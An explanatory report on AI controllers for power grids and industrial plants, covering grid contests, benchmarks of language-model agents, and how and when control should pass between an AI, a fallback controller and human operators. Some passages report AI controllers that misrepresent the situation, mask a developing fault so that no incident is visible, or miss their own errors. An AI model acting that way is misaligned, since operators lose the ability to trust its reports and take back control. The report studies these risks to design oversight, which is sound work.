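After a short circuit, the voltage on a grid may stay low for several seconds, and if it doesn't recover, the grid can collapse. *Under-voltage load shedding* disconnects some customers so that the voltage recovers for the rest. Conventional relays follow fixed rules, such as cutting a set amount of demand once the voltage has been below a threshold for a set time. Because the rules are the same whether the grid is lightly or heavily loaded, the relays can cut too little, too much or too late.

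Huang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to load shedding and generator braking in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Generator braking briefly switches on a large resistor to absorb surplus energy when generators speed up after a fault. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Yue and Wang trained a controller to meet voltage requirements that change with the time since the fault. In their simulations, it was faster and more effective than a conventional relay.

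Load shedding is used in the emergency state, when some customers have to lose power. Most of the tests below stop before that point. A relay with fixed settings is a weak baseline, and a controller that performs better on average can still leave the voltage too low after a particular fault. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) and *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) address this weakness by building safety into the learning.

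### The grid contests

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has organised a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. In the 2019 contest, competitors' programs could only change how lines and substations were connected. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the leading entries beat simple baselines and that reinforcement learning did best.

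The contest held in late 2020 was harder and attracted over 300 participants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. Every five simulated minutes, the agent received the complete state of the grid. It could reconnect equipment at a substation, change the output of power plants or do nothing. It could also try an action in the simulator before choosing it. The run ended after a week, or as soon as any customer lost power.

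There were two tracks. In the robustness track, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents trained on five energy mixes with 10% to 30% renewables, then had to run grids with other mixes in the same range.

The organisers tested each agent on 24 weeks it had not seen. An agent scored 0 for a week if it did no better than taking no action, 80 if it kept the grid running to the end, and up to 100 if it also cut costs. An immediate blackout scored −100. The Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 for robustness and 51 for adaptability. RTE's own rule-based expert system scored about 25. Both of Baidu's averages were below 80, so its agent failed to complete at least some of the weeks.

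Marot and colleagues call one demonstration "super-human". E&E News reported in 2021 that the term referred to Baidu's agent combining five grid tasks, whereas the most capable people can handle about three. The contest organisers also concluded that learned agents eventually fail in some emergencies that people could probably solve, and recommended pairing the agents with human operators. The 2021 contest required agents to call for human help.

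The 2022 contest used a grid with 118 substations. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compares several agents on this grid, repeating the tests with 20 random seeds. With no action, the grid typically lasted 19 hours. A "greedy" program, which simulates the available actions and picks the one with the best immediate result, kept it running for about 3.5 days. A reinforcement-learning agent called Senior kept it running for 3.4 days, and an agent called TopoAgent for 4.3. Their average scores were between 37 and 41, again far below the score of 80 for completing every week.

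The greedy program learns nothing, so its result shows how much of the agents' success can come from access to a good simulator. In the 2020 contest, all the top ten teams in each track used the simulator to check actions. The learned agents' main advantage may be speed. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that a greedy program took much longer than learned agents to choose an action. The survey's basic learned agent survived 87% of time steps on average but did not complete every run.

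The strongest entries also combine learning with conventional rules. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes the winner of the 2023 contest as a mixture of earlier approaches and safety rules that was highly specialised for one grid. The win is therefore weak evidence about how well a learned component would perform alone or on another grid.

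### Severe or unfamiliar?

*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested controllers on a 14-bus grid with and without an opponent that disconnected lines. The table gives its average results in days, converted from five-minute steps.

| Controller | Without attacks | With attacks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 5.3 days | 1.2 days | 77% |
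| Greedy search | 26.8 days | 2.2 days | 92% |
| Several learned agents with a learned coordinator | 26.1 days | 3.9 days | 85% |

Much of the reduction in the last row must come from the attacks making the task harder, because the grid also lasted 77% less time under attack when nobody controlled it, and doing nothing doesn't depend on training that could fail to carry over. The row alone therefore does not show that learned controllers break down in unfamiliar conditions. Under attack, the learned agents lasted longer on average than the greedy search, although their results varied widely between scenarios.

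The same type of learned controller survived almost every attack on a much smaller 5-bus grid. A demonstration on a small grid can therefore mislead people about how a controller would handle the same kind of disturbance on a larger one.

The contests also don't show whether agents can handle unfamiliar faults. The final ranking used new weeks, but they came from the same statistical distribution as the weeks on which teams had received feedback. In the adaptability track, the energy mixes were new but lay within the range used in training. An agent that copes with 20% renewables after training on 10% and 30% may still fail at 50%, or when a whole substation is lost.

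Marot and colleagues report that agents trained against an opponent that disconnected power lines became more robust than agents trained without one. Engineers should therefore expect worse results for any kind of emergency they leave out of training. To measure that gap, they would need to test one controller on two sets of equally severe faults, only one of which was included in its training.

### RL2Grid

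The contest results come from specialised agents, each with its own inputs and permitted actions. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard benchmark, developed with RTE and other grid operators, to compare common reinforcement-learning algorithms on equal terms. Each agent must run a grid for a simulated month in five-minute steps, and its score is the share of the month it keeps the grid running.

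The researchers also combined the algorithms with two rules based on operators' practice. Under one, the controller takes no action while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Under the other, it gradually returns the grid to its original layout once the danger has passed. With either rule, the learned agent acts only when a line is close to its limit.

The table gives the best average result for each grid when agents chose from 50 possible changes to the grid's layout, the easiest level.

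| Grid | Disturbances | Best algorithm alone | Best algorithm with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Planned maintenance | 74% of the month | 99% |
| 36 buses | Maintenance and unexpected line losses | 6% | 29% |
| 118 buses | Maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 buses with batteries | Maintenance and unexpected line losses | 7% | 28% |

The best agent survived almost the whole month on the small grid. On the larger ones, even the best combination failed after an average of nine days or less. Unexpected line losses cannot be the only reason for these earlier failures, because the 118-bus grid without them had the lowest score in the last column. When agents could change only the output of power plants, no algorithm survived more than 25% of the month on any grid.

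These scores are a starting point for research and don't show the limit of what AI can do, because the researchers used basic algorithms and stopped training after 48 hours. On the 14-bus grid, a simple rule of doing nothing while the grid was healthy raised the best survival rate from 74% to 99%, probably because it removed many chances to make a mistake.

Marchesini and colleagues also tried to teach one algorithm to respect safety limits by penalising it during training for overloading lines, or for cutting off customers or parts of the grid. The algorithm performed worse as a result. It struggled even on the 14-bus grid, and its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without the penalties. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task harder to learn. A safety filter avoids this particular problem because it checks each action separately, whatever the agent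 has learned.

### Language models on the grid

A language-model agent usually leaves the calculations to conventional grid software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that repairs overloads and voltage problems in a simulated grid. The agent looks up the state of the grid, chooses an action such as changing a generator's output, and recalculates the power flows. If problems remain, it tries again, up to 50 times. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), the model also tests its plan on a copy of the grid before applying it.

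On simple tasks, such agents can be very consistent. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), an agent ran 120 simulation sessions with four language models and issued the correct commands every time. *GridMind* (2025) found that answers to a standard cost-minimising problem were consistent in quality across models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, because conventional software did the calculations.

Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, set a task closer to an emergency. Each agent received a list of ten possible short circuits and records of similar cases. It had to pick the three most dangerous, simulate them, recognise which one would make the grid unstable and test possible remedies. Each model had ten attempts:

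- Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time.
- Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded nine times.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded seven times.
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, never succeeded.

Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they could not operate the simulation software properly, not because they misjudged the danger. A typical run took six to 12 minutes. In the earlier example of a city that loses one of its three supply lines, an agent could finish such a study within the 20 minutes available, but operators would have as little as eight minutes left to act on it.

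This task was much easier than a real search because the list had only ten faults. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 worst of 1,035 possible double outages on a 39-bus grid and let them check up to 80. They repeated the test under eight operating conditions. On average, GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst cases, compared with 52% for a short program that checked the most heavily loaded lines first and 8% for random checks. GPT-5.5 could have called the same ranking tool that the program used.

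GPT-5.5's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the eight conditions, compared with two points for the short program. In an emergency, an operator would not know whether the agent was performing well or badly.

The other models performed worse, partly because of basic mistakes. Command-R-35B wrote line numbers in the wrong format about 51 times per run, and the test software had to correct them. It found some dangerous outages but submitted a final report in only one of the eight runs. Mistral-Nemo-12B repeated earlier checks and stopped after using about a third of its budget. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by redispatching power plants, although they had a tool for it.

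Agents' checks on their own work may not catch such mistakes. In *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026), two agents studied how a simulated 2,000-bus Texas grid would ride through disturbances. Their own checks caught two errors, while the researchers caught six.

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores may understate what current agents can do. But the tests all involved studies or simulated grids, so a better score would not show that an agent could safely operate live equipment.

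### Language models in a simulated plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested language-model agents as the operators of two small simulated plants: a mixing unit with four tanks and a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. Monitoring software detects a fault and identifies it for the agents. One agent chooses a safe state to aim for, and another chooses which pumps and valves to use or what temperature, level and flow to set. A simulation tests the proposal, and fixed rules accept or reject it. If the agents cannot produce an acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

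The researchers tried each fault ten times with two of OpenAI's smaller models.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump, clogged pipe or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing unit: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouling that reduces cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
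| Reactor: cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

GPT-4o-mini's errors were systematic. When the mixing unit's main pump was degraded, the model chose all the right equipment but often switched on the main pump as well. In total, 71 of its 184 commands to switch something on were wrong. With the stuck cooling valve, feedback from the simulation never corrected a run in which the model's first proposal was unsafe. Giving the model more attempts is therefore a poor safeguard.

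The checks came before any action and the safety system remained available, so a rejected plan did not mean an accident. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the reactor had to fall back on its conventional controls, even when it could keep operating. The results therefore measure how often the agents were useful, and are much weaker evidence of how often the whole setup would be unsafe.

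Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and the model. In the earlier reactor example, the operator had just over three minutes between the alarm and the shutdown, so the slower recoveries would use about a quarter of that time. The researchers rule out such agents for tasks that need a response within milliseconds.

Both models are old by current standards, and the researchers chose them for speed and low cost. A stronger model might avoid GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, but the simulation could still check plans only against faults that engineers have already modelled. For a new type of fault, the simulation might approve a dangerous plan or reject a good one. The experiment included no such faults, so its success rates apply only to known ones.

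The mixing unit has tanks, pumps and valves like a waterworks, but the tests did not include a storm, a burst main or contaminated water. Both plants are much simpler than the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant in which one fault can disturb several connected units. Vyas and colleagues list larger plants as future work.

### What the simulations leave out

The contests end a run as soon as any customer loses power. This rule suits a test of prevention, but it excludes decisions operators must make in the emergency and restoration states. In the example of the three supply lines, cutting off 100 MW to save the other 800 MW would count as a failure. Agents also get no practice reconnecting customers after a blackout.

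These simulations also do little to test how agents handle wrong measurements. Contest agents receive the complete, correct state of the grid at every step, and the simulator they use to try out actions behaves like the grid they control. A real operator may have a failed sensor or an outdated model of the grid, and an agent that relies on simulating each action could then choose badly, as the water tank's safety filter did during the fire. The plant experiment included a bad sensor, but the monitoring software reported the fault to the agents.

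In these contests, the agent's command always reaches the equipment, and the next observation always arrives. In a real emergency, a storm that damages power lines can also cut the link to a substation, leaving a controller unsure whether a breaker has opened.

Invalid commands are also less serious in a simulation. On a real grid, reconnecting a line under maintenance could energize a conductor that a repair crew is touching. According to *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), the contest software classes such an attempt as illegal, and researchers can discourage it with a lower reward.

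The simulated grids are also much smaller than most real ones, and the tests don't cover every possible failure. Marchesini and colleagues point out that their benchmark disconnects lines at random instead of removing each component in turn, so an agent can do well without ever facing the most dangerous loss.

Finally, the contest agent controls the grid alone, whereas Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that several operators act on the same interconnected grid at once and find it hard to coordinate. If an AI controller and an operator in a neighbouring control room move power onto the same line at the same time, they could overload it even if each action would be safe on its own.

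## When should control pass from the AI to a human, and when back?

Control should pass to whichever controller is likely to do the least harm in the time available. In a fast emergency, that is often a conventional fallback controller, because a person can't act in time and the AI may face conditions unlike its training data. People become the better choice when they have time to study the problem. The right moment is hard to recognise, and research on timing relies mainly on simulations.

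### The dispute over authority in a crisis

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that an AI system should have less authority as a crisis departs from past data. Learned systems can cope with ordinary variation, but a crisis may combine failures in ways that have never been recorded. The AI may then fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically, just when a mistake would do the most harm. People are better at interpreting a new situation and deciding what matters most, although stress and too much information also impair their judgement.

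Tom Alrich, who blogs about the security rules for the North American grid, takes a stricter position in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* He argues that AI agents based on language models should never control grid equipment. If an agent can switch off a line in an emergency, nobody can be certain that it will never do so in response to an emergency that doesn't exist. Nor can anyone fully audit the model or prove that a fault won't return in a slightly different form. Alrich doesn't object to a model advising an authorised person, but he says the grid needs "100% certainty", a standard that human operators and conventional relays don't meet either.

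The opposing argument is that some emergencies are over before a person can react. When a city loses its last supply line, its grid frequency can collapse within seconds, so an operator given control couldn't act in time. Harel, in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, adds that a badly timed handover can itself cause an accident. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misread the situation and pulled the nose up during a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Harel thinks automation should override people when they have too little time to prevent an accident. But his cases are famous transport accidents, so they don't show how often handovers succeed.

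In a single emergency, the AI may be unreliable and the operator too slow, so the options for control should include a fallback controller.

### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen assign authority to each function separately, so one grid or plant can use several oversight modes at once.

| Oversight mode | Role of people | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| No routine human role | None during operation; engineers build in limits and fallbacks | Routine operation, and stabilising equipment faster than people can act |
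| Human supervision | Watch the AI and interrupt or override it if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human approval of each action | Approve an action before the AI can carry it out | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network and other decisions with serious consequences |
| Human setting of goals and limits | Decide priorities, safety limits and when to escalate | Large failures and unexpected crises |

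A supervised AI acts unless an operator stops it, while an AI that needs approval waits until an operator agrees. If the operator is busy with another alarm, the first carries on and the second keeps waiting. Either can be dangerous, depending on whether acting or waiting does more harm.

In the example of the city with three supply lines, relays would isolate the fallen line without human involvement. Over the next 20 minutes, operators would approve each change to the power plants. If the last line failed, automatic devices would disconnect customers in an order that people had chosen months earlier, so people would still control the priorities even though they could not act at that moment.

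The scheme is conceptual, and Sharma and Pursiainen did not test it. It also leaves some cases open. It calls for human approval to reconfigure a network, but stopping a cascade may require reconfiguration within seconds. In such cases, an owner has to compare how well the AI and a human operator would perform in the time available.

### Choosing the lowest expected loss

The basic rule is to choose the controller with the lowest expected loss:

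expected loss = probability of failure × harm if it fails + cost of the transfer

Suppose conditions are unfamiliar, a failure does the same harm whoever is in control, and transferring control has no drawbacks. The failure probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Time available | AI controller | Fallback controller | Human | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | Fallback controller |
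| Two minutes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Fallback controller |
| Thirty minutes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Human |

The AI should give up control in all three cases, but a human is needed only in the last one. How quickly real operators can take over is a separate question, and their failure rates may be higher or lower than these.

The answer changes if there is no automatic fallback, as at Yokkaichi. With two minutes available, the AI would fail with probability 0.2 and the human with probability 0.5, so the AI should stay in control. An owner who wants to remove the AI from control in fast emergencies therefore has to build an automatic fallback first.

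The choice also depends on how much damage each kind of failure does. If a human mistake did three times as much damage as a failure of the fallback, the human's expected loss with thirty minutes available would be 0.15, compared with 0.1 for the fallback, so the fallback would be the better choice even in the slowest case.

An operator may not respond at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) includes this in the calculation by subtracting the cost of waiting from the quality of the eventual decision, and weighting each possible response time by its probability. Suppose the AI calls an operator, and the fallback takes over if nobody answers within five minutes. An operator who answers has a failure probability of 0.05. The delay raises the fallback's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.15. If there is a 60% chance of an answer, the overall failure probability is:

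0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09

That is slightly better than using the fallback immediately. If the chance of an answer is only 40%, the result is 0.11, and waiting is worse. If the fallback can hold the system steady without using up other options, starting it at once while calling the operator is better still.

The rule's weakness is that it relies on estimates. Serious emergencies are too rare to measure an AI controller's failure probability directly, as the earlier risk calculations showed. An owner can still check whether less favourable estimates would change the decision. In the two-second case, for instance, the fallback remains the best choice as long as it is more reliable than the AI.

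### Triggers for a handback

The rule needs a trigger, a measurable sign that the AI is no longer the best controller. The *operating state* is the easiest trigger to audit, because its thresholds don't depend on the AI. In the three-line example, the grid enters the alert state when the first line fails and the emergency state 20 minutes later. Operators get those 20 minutes if the AI hands back control at the alert state, but almost no time if it waits for the emergency state. However, the operating state doesn't show whether the conditions are unfamiliar to the AI, which may have trained on that line failure many times.

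*Detection of unfamiliar conditions* addresses this by comparing current readings with the training data. It can miss a change that leaves the readings looking normal, such as the reactor's more active catalyst.

Engineers can also train several models separately and look for *disagreement between models*. But models trained on similar records may all recommend the same wrong action, and two different actions may both be safe. It therefore helps to compare the models' predictions of what will happen as well as their recommendations.

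A *shrinking safety margin* shows how much time is left before an accident. Harel estimates that time by dividing the distance to a dangerous limit by the rate of change. A temperature of 35°C that is rising by 2°C a minute, for instance, is predicted to reach a limit of 80°C in 22.5 minutes. When several measurements give different times, he uses the shortest. In his example, operators get a warning at 60°C and automation takes over at 70°C. At the same rate of change, the warning would come ten minutes before the limit and the takeover five minutes before it.

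This prediction can fail if the AI is compensating for a fault, like the reactor's weakening pump. The temperature then stays steady, so the predicted time stays infinite until the cooling valve is fully open. The trigger should therefore also depend on how much control capacity is left. If the valve is 60% open and opening by two percentage points a minute, the AI will run out of cooling capacity in 20 minutes.

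*Recent errors* include operator overrides, badly wrong predictions and actions that a safety filter had to correct. They are direct evidence about the AI's performance, but they are available only after something has gone wrong.

Operators should also be able to start a handback themselves. Staff at Yokkaichi phoned to ask if they could stop the AI. They would have needed clear authority to stop it without asking.

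### False alarms and late alarms

An owner could hand control back whenever any one trigger fires, but false alarms then add up. If five independent triggers each give a false alarm on 2% of days, there will be at least one false alarm on almost 10% of days. Waiting until several triggers agree reduces false alarms but delays the handback.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* describes how to choose whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The choice depends on how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how likely a failure is.

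The same reasoning gives a threshold for a handback. Suppose the AI fails in 2% of familiar emergencies and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and the fallback fails in 10% of both. If *u* is the probability that an emergency is unfamiliar, the AI's failure probability is:

0.02 + 0.18*u*

This exceeds 0.1 when *u* is above 44%, so control should pass to the fallback above that point.

Suppose 10% of emergencies are unfamiliar and a detector recognises 90% of them. If it also gives a false alarm in 5% of familiar emergencies, an alarm means a 67% chance that conditions are unfamiliar, and handing control to a human makes sense. If it gives a false alarm in 20% of familiar emergencies, the chance is only 33%, and the AI should keep control unless other evidence favours handing it over. A detector that catches most unfamiliar emergencies can therefore still be a poor trigger by itself if it gives too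 many false alarms.

When control passes to a person, false alarms also use up the operator's attention. The 2021 grid contest included an attempt to measure this effect.

### The alarm-budget contest

By 2021, the agents in RTE's contests had improved but still failed too often to run a grid alone. Marot (2022) said in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* that operators would not trust such agents. The organisers therefore asked whether an imperfect agent could at least warn an operator before it failed.

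*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, which attracted 100 participants. The simulated grid worked much as in the earlier contests, with an automated opponent that disconnected one line about once a day, for two to eight hours. Agents could now also send an alarm for one of three regions.

Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention budget. The budget could hold at most three units and recovered by 1.5 units a day, so an agent could send an alarm about every 16 hours over the long run. An agent that sent several alarms early might be unable to send another when it needed help.

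The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout. An alarm in the last ten minutes did not count, because an operator would have no time to study the problem. One sent more than an hour ahead did not count either, because it was too vague. For a valid alarm sent *m* minutes before a blackout, the published formula was:

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × region factor

The region factor was 1 for the correct region and 0.67 for a wrong one. If the agent sent several valid alarms, only the best one counted. An agent scored 100 if it avoided a blackout and −200 if one happened without a valid alarm. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid determined the rest.

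The organisers tested agents on 24 simulated weeks. The two best agents each completed 16.

| Result | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57 | 48 |
| Alarm score | 52 | 31 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one unit of attention left | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner looked ahead up to 20 minutes, in five-minute steps, and sent an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up often reacted as soon as an overload appeared. In one week, it sent its last scored alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of attention budget.

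In most failures without a valid alarm, the last warning came only ten minutes beforehand, often just after the opponent had disconnected a major line. Some successful alarms were also partly luck. In two of the weeks, Marot and colleagues think the agents would have sent a later alarm if they had not run out of budget.

The agents were worse at locating the problem. Their published scores fit a slightly more generous formula, in which the fraction |35 − *m*| / 25 is squared. If they were calculated that way, only one of the nine valid alarms named the correct region. An operator who trusted the other eight would have looked in the wrong place first.

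Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other controllers over 24 simulated months. The passive controller did nothing, and the active one used simulations to find corrective actions. A rule that sent an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded warned successfully in 14 months for the passive controller and 10 for the active one. Adding a simulation of possible further line losses raised these figures to 21 and 13. The active controller's failures were harder to predict because it solved the easy problems itself. A more capable AI may therefore fail less often but with less obvious warning.

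No human operator took part in these tests, and alarms did not affect the grid. The results show how often agents sent a timely warning, but not how often an operator could have used it to prevent the blackout.

### When one error makes another more likely

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines recent errors as a trigger for transferring control. Its model switches between autonomous AI operation and a mode in which a human directs the work with AI assistance. It includes incidents in which the AI misrepresents the situation and incidents in which it proposes or takes an invalid action.

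The incident rate is *self-exciting*, which means that each incident temporarily makes others more likely. With the values that Yan and colleagues chose, the combined rate of both kinds is:

rate = 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − *e*) × sum of (1 + 2*s*)^(−1.5) over all past incidents

Here *s* is the time since each incident and *e* is the effort spent on checking the AI's work, from 0 to 1. Each simulated project lasts eight abstract time units. In autonomous operation, where *e* is only 0.01, one incident raises the rate from 0.6 to about 1.1, and three in quick succession raise it to about 2.1. The effect of each incident falls by about four-fifths within one time unit. When a human checks the work with an effort of 0.8, the same three incidents raise the rate to only 0.9.

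This resembles the branching model of blackouts. Over a long period without checking, each incident leads to about 0.5 others on average, so *r* is 0.5.

In the model, human operation has a fixed cost of 3.25 per time unit, compared with 1.5 for the AI. Each switch between them costs 0.2, and trying to switch quickly costs extra. The model adds these costs to the cost of the work and checking and a penalty for unstable results, then weighs the total against the quality of the project.

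The policy controls the rate of switching but not the exact moment. Even at the maximum rate, the average wait is a quarter of a time unit, and there is a 14% chance of no switch within half a unit. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model does not include.

The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, and its inputs include the quality of the project, the number of incidents so far and a set of memory values. Each incident raises these values, which then fade at different speeds, so the policy can distinguish a recent cluster from the same number of incidents spread over a long period. In one example run, the policy increased the takeover rate after incidents under AI control. During quiet periods under human control, it reduced checking and became more likely to return control to the AI.

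The table shows the average overall score from 4,096 simulated runs for each starting mode. Higher scores, meaning less negative ones, are better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI | Starting with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without incident memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
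| AI always in control | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Human always in control | Not applicable | −96.0 |

The learning algorithm did better than permanent human control with incident memory and worse without it. But the uncertainty estimates don't include variation between training runs, and the same memory did not improve two other learning algorithms.

The policy was sensitive to the strength of self-excitation, meaning how strongly errors cluster. In runs that started with the AI in control, the human was in control 0.9% of the time at half the normal strength, 46% at normal strength and 74% at one and a half times normal strength. An owner who underestimated this strength would therefore leave the AI in control for too long.

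The amount of human control also depended on cost. When the fixed cost of human operation rose from 75% to 125% of its normal value, human control fell from 76% to 14% of the time. The average number of incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run, which the policy allowed because preventing them had become more expensive. If a plant's owner left harm to neighbours or customers out of the cost estimates, the same method would recommend too little human control.

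### What a plant would need

Yan and colleagues' evidence that errors cluster comes from software agents. They reviewed 163 coding sessions, fitted their models to 85 and tested them on the other 78. Including earlier incidents improved predictions in four of the five projects, but only eight of the test sessions contained more than one incident. A second set of 950 runs on multi-step computer tasks gave a similar result. Some of the clustering may come from hard tasks that cause several errors independently, just as a storm can bring down several unconnected power lines. The switching experiments were entirely synthetic.

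To apply the method to a plant, engineers would first have to define what counts as an incident. Accidents are too rare, so they would need to count smaller events, such as corrections by a safety filter or large prediction errors. They would also have to detect these events quickly, because the model assumes that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately. But an AI controller that masks a weakening pump may produce no visible incident until the cooling runs out. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delayed detection could let incidents accumulate before a takeover.

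The engineers would then have to measure how much human checking reduces errors and replace the abstract project with a tested simulation of the plant. They would also have to make the human's performance depend on the time available and add a fallback controller, which the model lacks. The plant would still need its separate safety instrumented system. Until engineers have done this work, the model can help show why error history matters, but its switching rates can't be used as plant settings.

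### Returning control to the AI

A plant needs two thresholds, one for handing control to a human and a stricter one for returning it to the AI. With a single threshold, small changes in the readings could switch control back and forth, and each transfer carries some risk.

In the earlier example, the AI and the fallback were equally good when the probability of unfamiliar conditions was 44%. Suppose each transfer adds 0.02 to the probability of failure. Transferring control from the AI to the fallback is then worthwhile only if the probability of unfamiliar conditions is above 56%, and returning it to the AI only if that probability is below 33%. Between those values, whichever controller is in charge should stay in charge.

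The full-information benchmark of Yan and colleagues works the same way. It switches control only if the expected gain is greater than the switching penalty of 0.2, so there is a range in which neither a takeover nor a return is worthwhile. When they doubled the penalty, the learned policy switched less often and stayed longer in its starting mode.

There are also reasons to make the threshold for returning control to the AI stricter than the disruption of switching control would alone require. Handing control to a human unnecessarily usually reduces efficiency somewhat, while returning it to the AI too early can cause another emergency when operators and equipment are already under strain. A quiet period is also weak evidence that the AI can safely resume control if a human or the fallback system was in control throughout.

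Yan's policy returns control more readily as the memory of past incidents fades. That may suit a temporary cluster of errors, but a systematic failure will recur, however long the operators wait, until someone finds and corrects the cause or adds a limit that prevents the same action.

Before a return, operators could require the following:

- The system has been in the normal state for a fixed period, and its readings are within the tested range.
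- Engineers have explained the handback and dealt with its cause.
- The AI has run as an advisory system, and its recommendations have been safe under current conditions.
- A named person approves the return, and the AI starts within narrow limits.

The advisory period has to be long enough to provide evidence that the AI's recommendations are safe. The number of independent safe recommendations needed is roughly three divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate, so 30 would support a failure rate below 10%. At one recommendation every five minutes, that takes two and a half hours, but successive recommendations are rarely independent, so the period needs to be longer. Calm conditions also provide little evidence about how the AI would perform in the kind of emergency that led to the handback.

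A very strict threshold for returning control to the AI adds risk if people are doing its work by hand. Operators at a plant like Yokkaichi could tire during a long return procedure, and their failure rate would rise. An automatic fallback removes much of this risk because it can run the plant while engineers investigate.

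## How is control handed over in each sector's emergency procedures?

A safe handover first limits what the AI can do, then gives control to a conventional fallback controller, and only then asks a person to take charge. This order ensures the equipment always has a working controller, even if nobody answers. Grids, water systems and plants had emergency procedures long before AI, but no utility or vendor appears to have published a full one for an AI controller, so any account of where the AI fits into existing procedures is mostly inference.

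### The transfer sequence

Suppose an AI controller sets the cooling valve of the reactor in the earlier examples, and one of the triggers for a handback has fired. The transfer then has six steps:

1. **Limit the AI.** The control system stops accepting new commands from the AI, or accepts only small changes in a safe direction.
2. **Start the fallback controller.** It begins to calculate its own setting from live readings, but doesn't move the valve yet.
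3. **Match the outputs.** The fallback adopts the valve's current position as its starting point and takes over.
4. **Tell the operator.** A display shows why the transfer happened, what the AI did last and which actions are still under way.
5. **Obtain acknowledgement.** The operator confirms that they have understood, ideally by entering something they have to look up, such as the valve's position.
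6. **Confirm who has control.** The display names one controller for each piece of equipment, and the control system rejects commands from any other.

The first three steps can take less than a second, while the others may take minutes. Freezing the AI's last setting is safe only for a short time. If the water tank in the earlier example is at 2.30 m with its pump off, the fallback has 30 seconds to start the pump before the level reaches 2.24 m.

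ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), requires a controllable AI system to make its state visible to whoever will control it and to accept and carry out their instructions. The new controller can be a person or another system, so control can pass to a conventional fallback system.

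In these terms, a transfer means that one controller releases *control points* and the other takes them over. Control points are the switches, functions and other parts of the system through which someone can act on it. The transfer doesn't itself change anything in the process. An operator who has confirmed control of the cooling valve, for example, still has to operate it to cool the reactor.

A transfer can also stop halfway. The AI in the two buildings described earlier chose 12 settings. If only seven of them passed to an operator, the AI would still control the other five, and both would be running the plant. Engineers can avoid this by making the transfer an atomic operation, the ISO/IEC term for one that happens either completely or not at all.

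The specification classifies uncertain states as unsafe. It also describes an "out of control" state, in which the system can't receive or execute instructions, for example because communications have failed. A handback command sent to the AI would have no effect in that state, so the switch that disconnects the AI should be outside the AI system, between it and the equipment.

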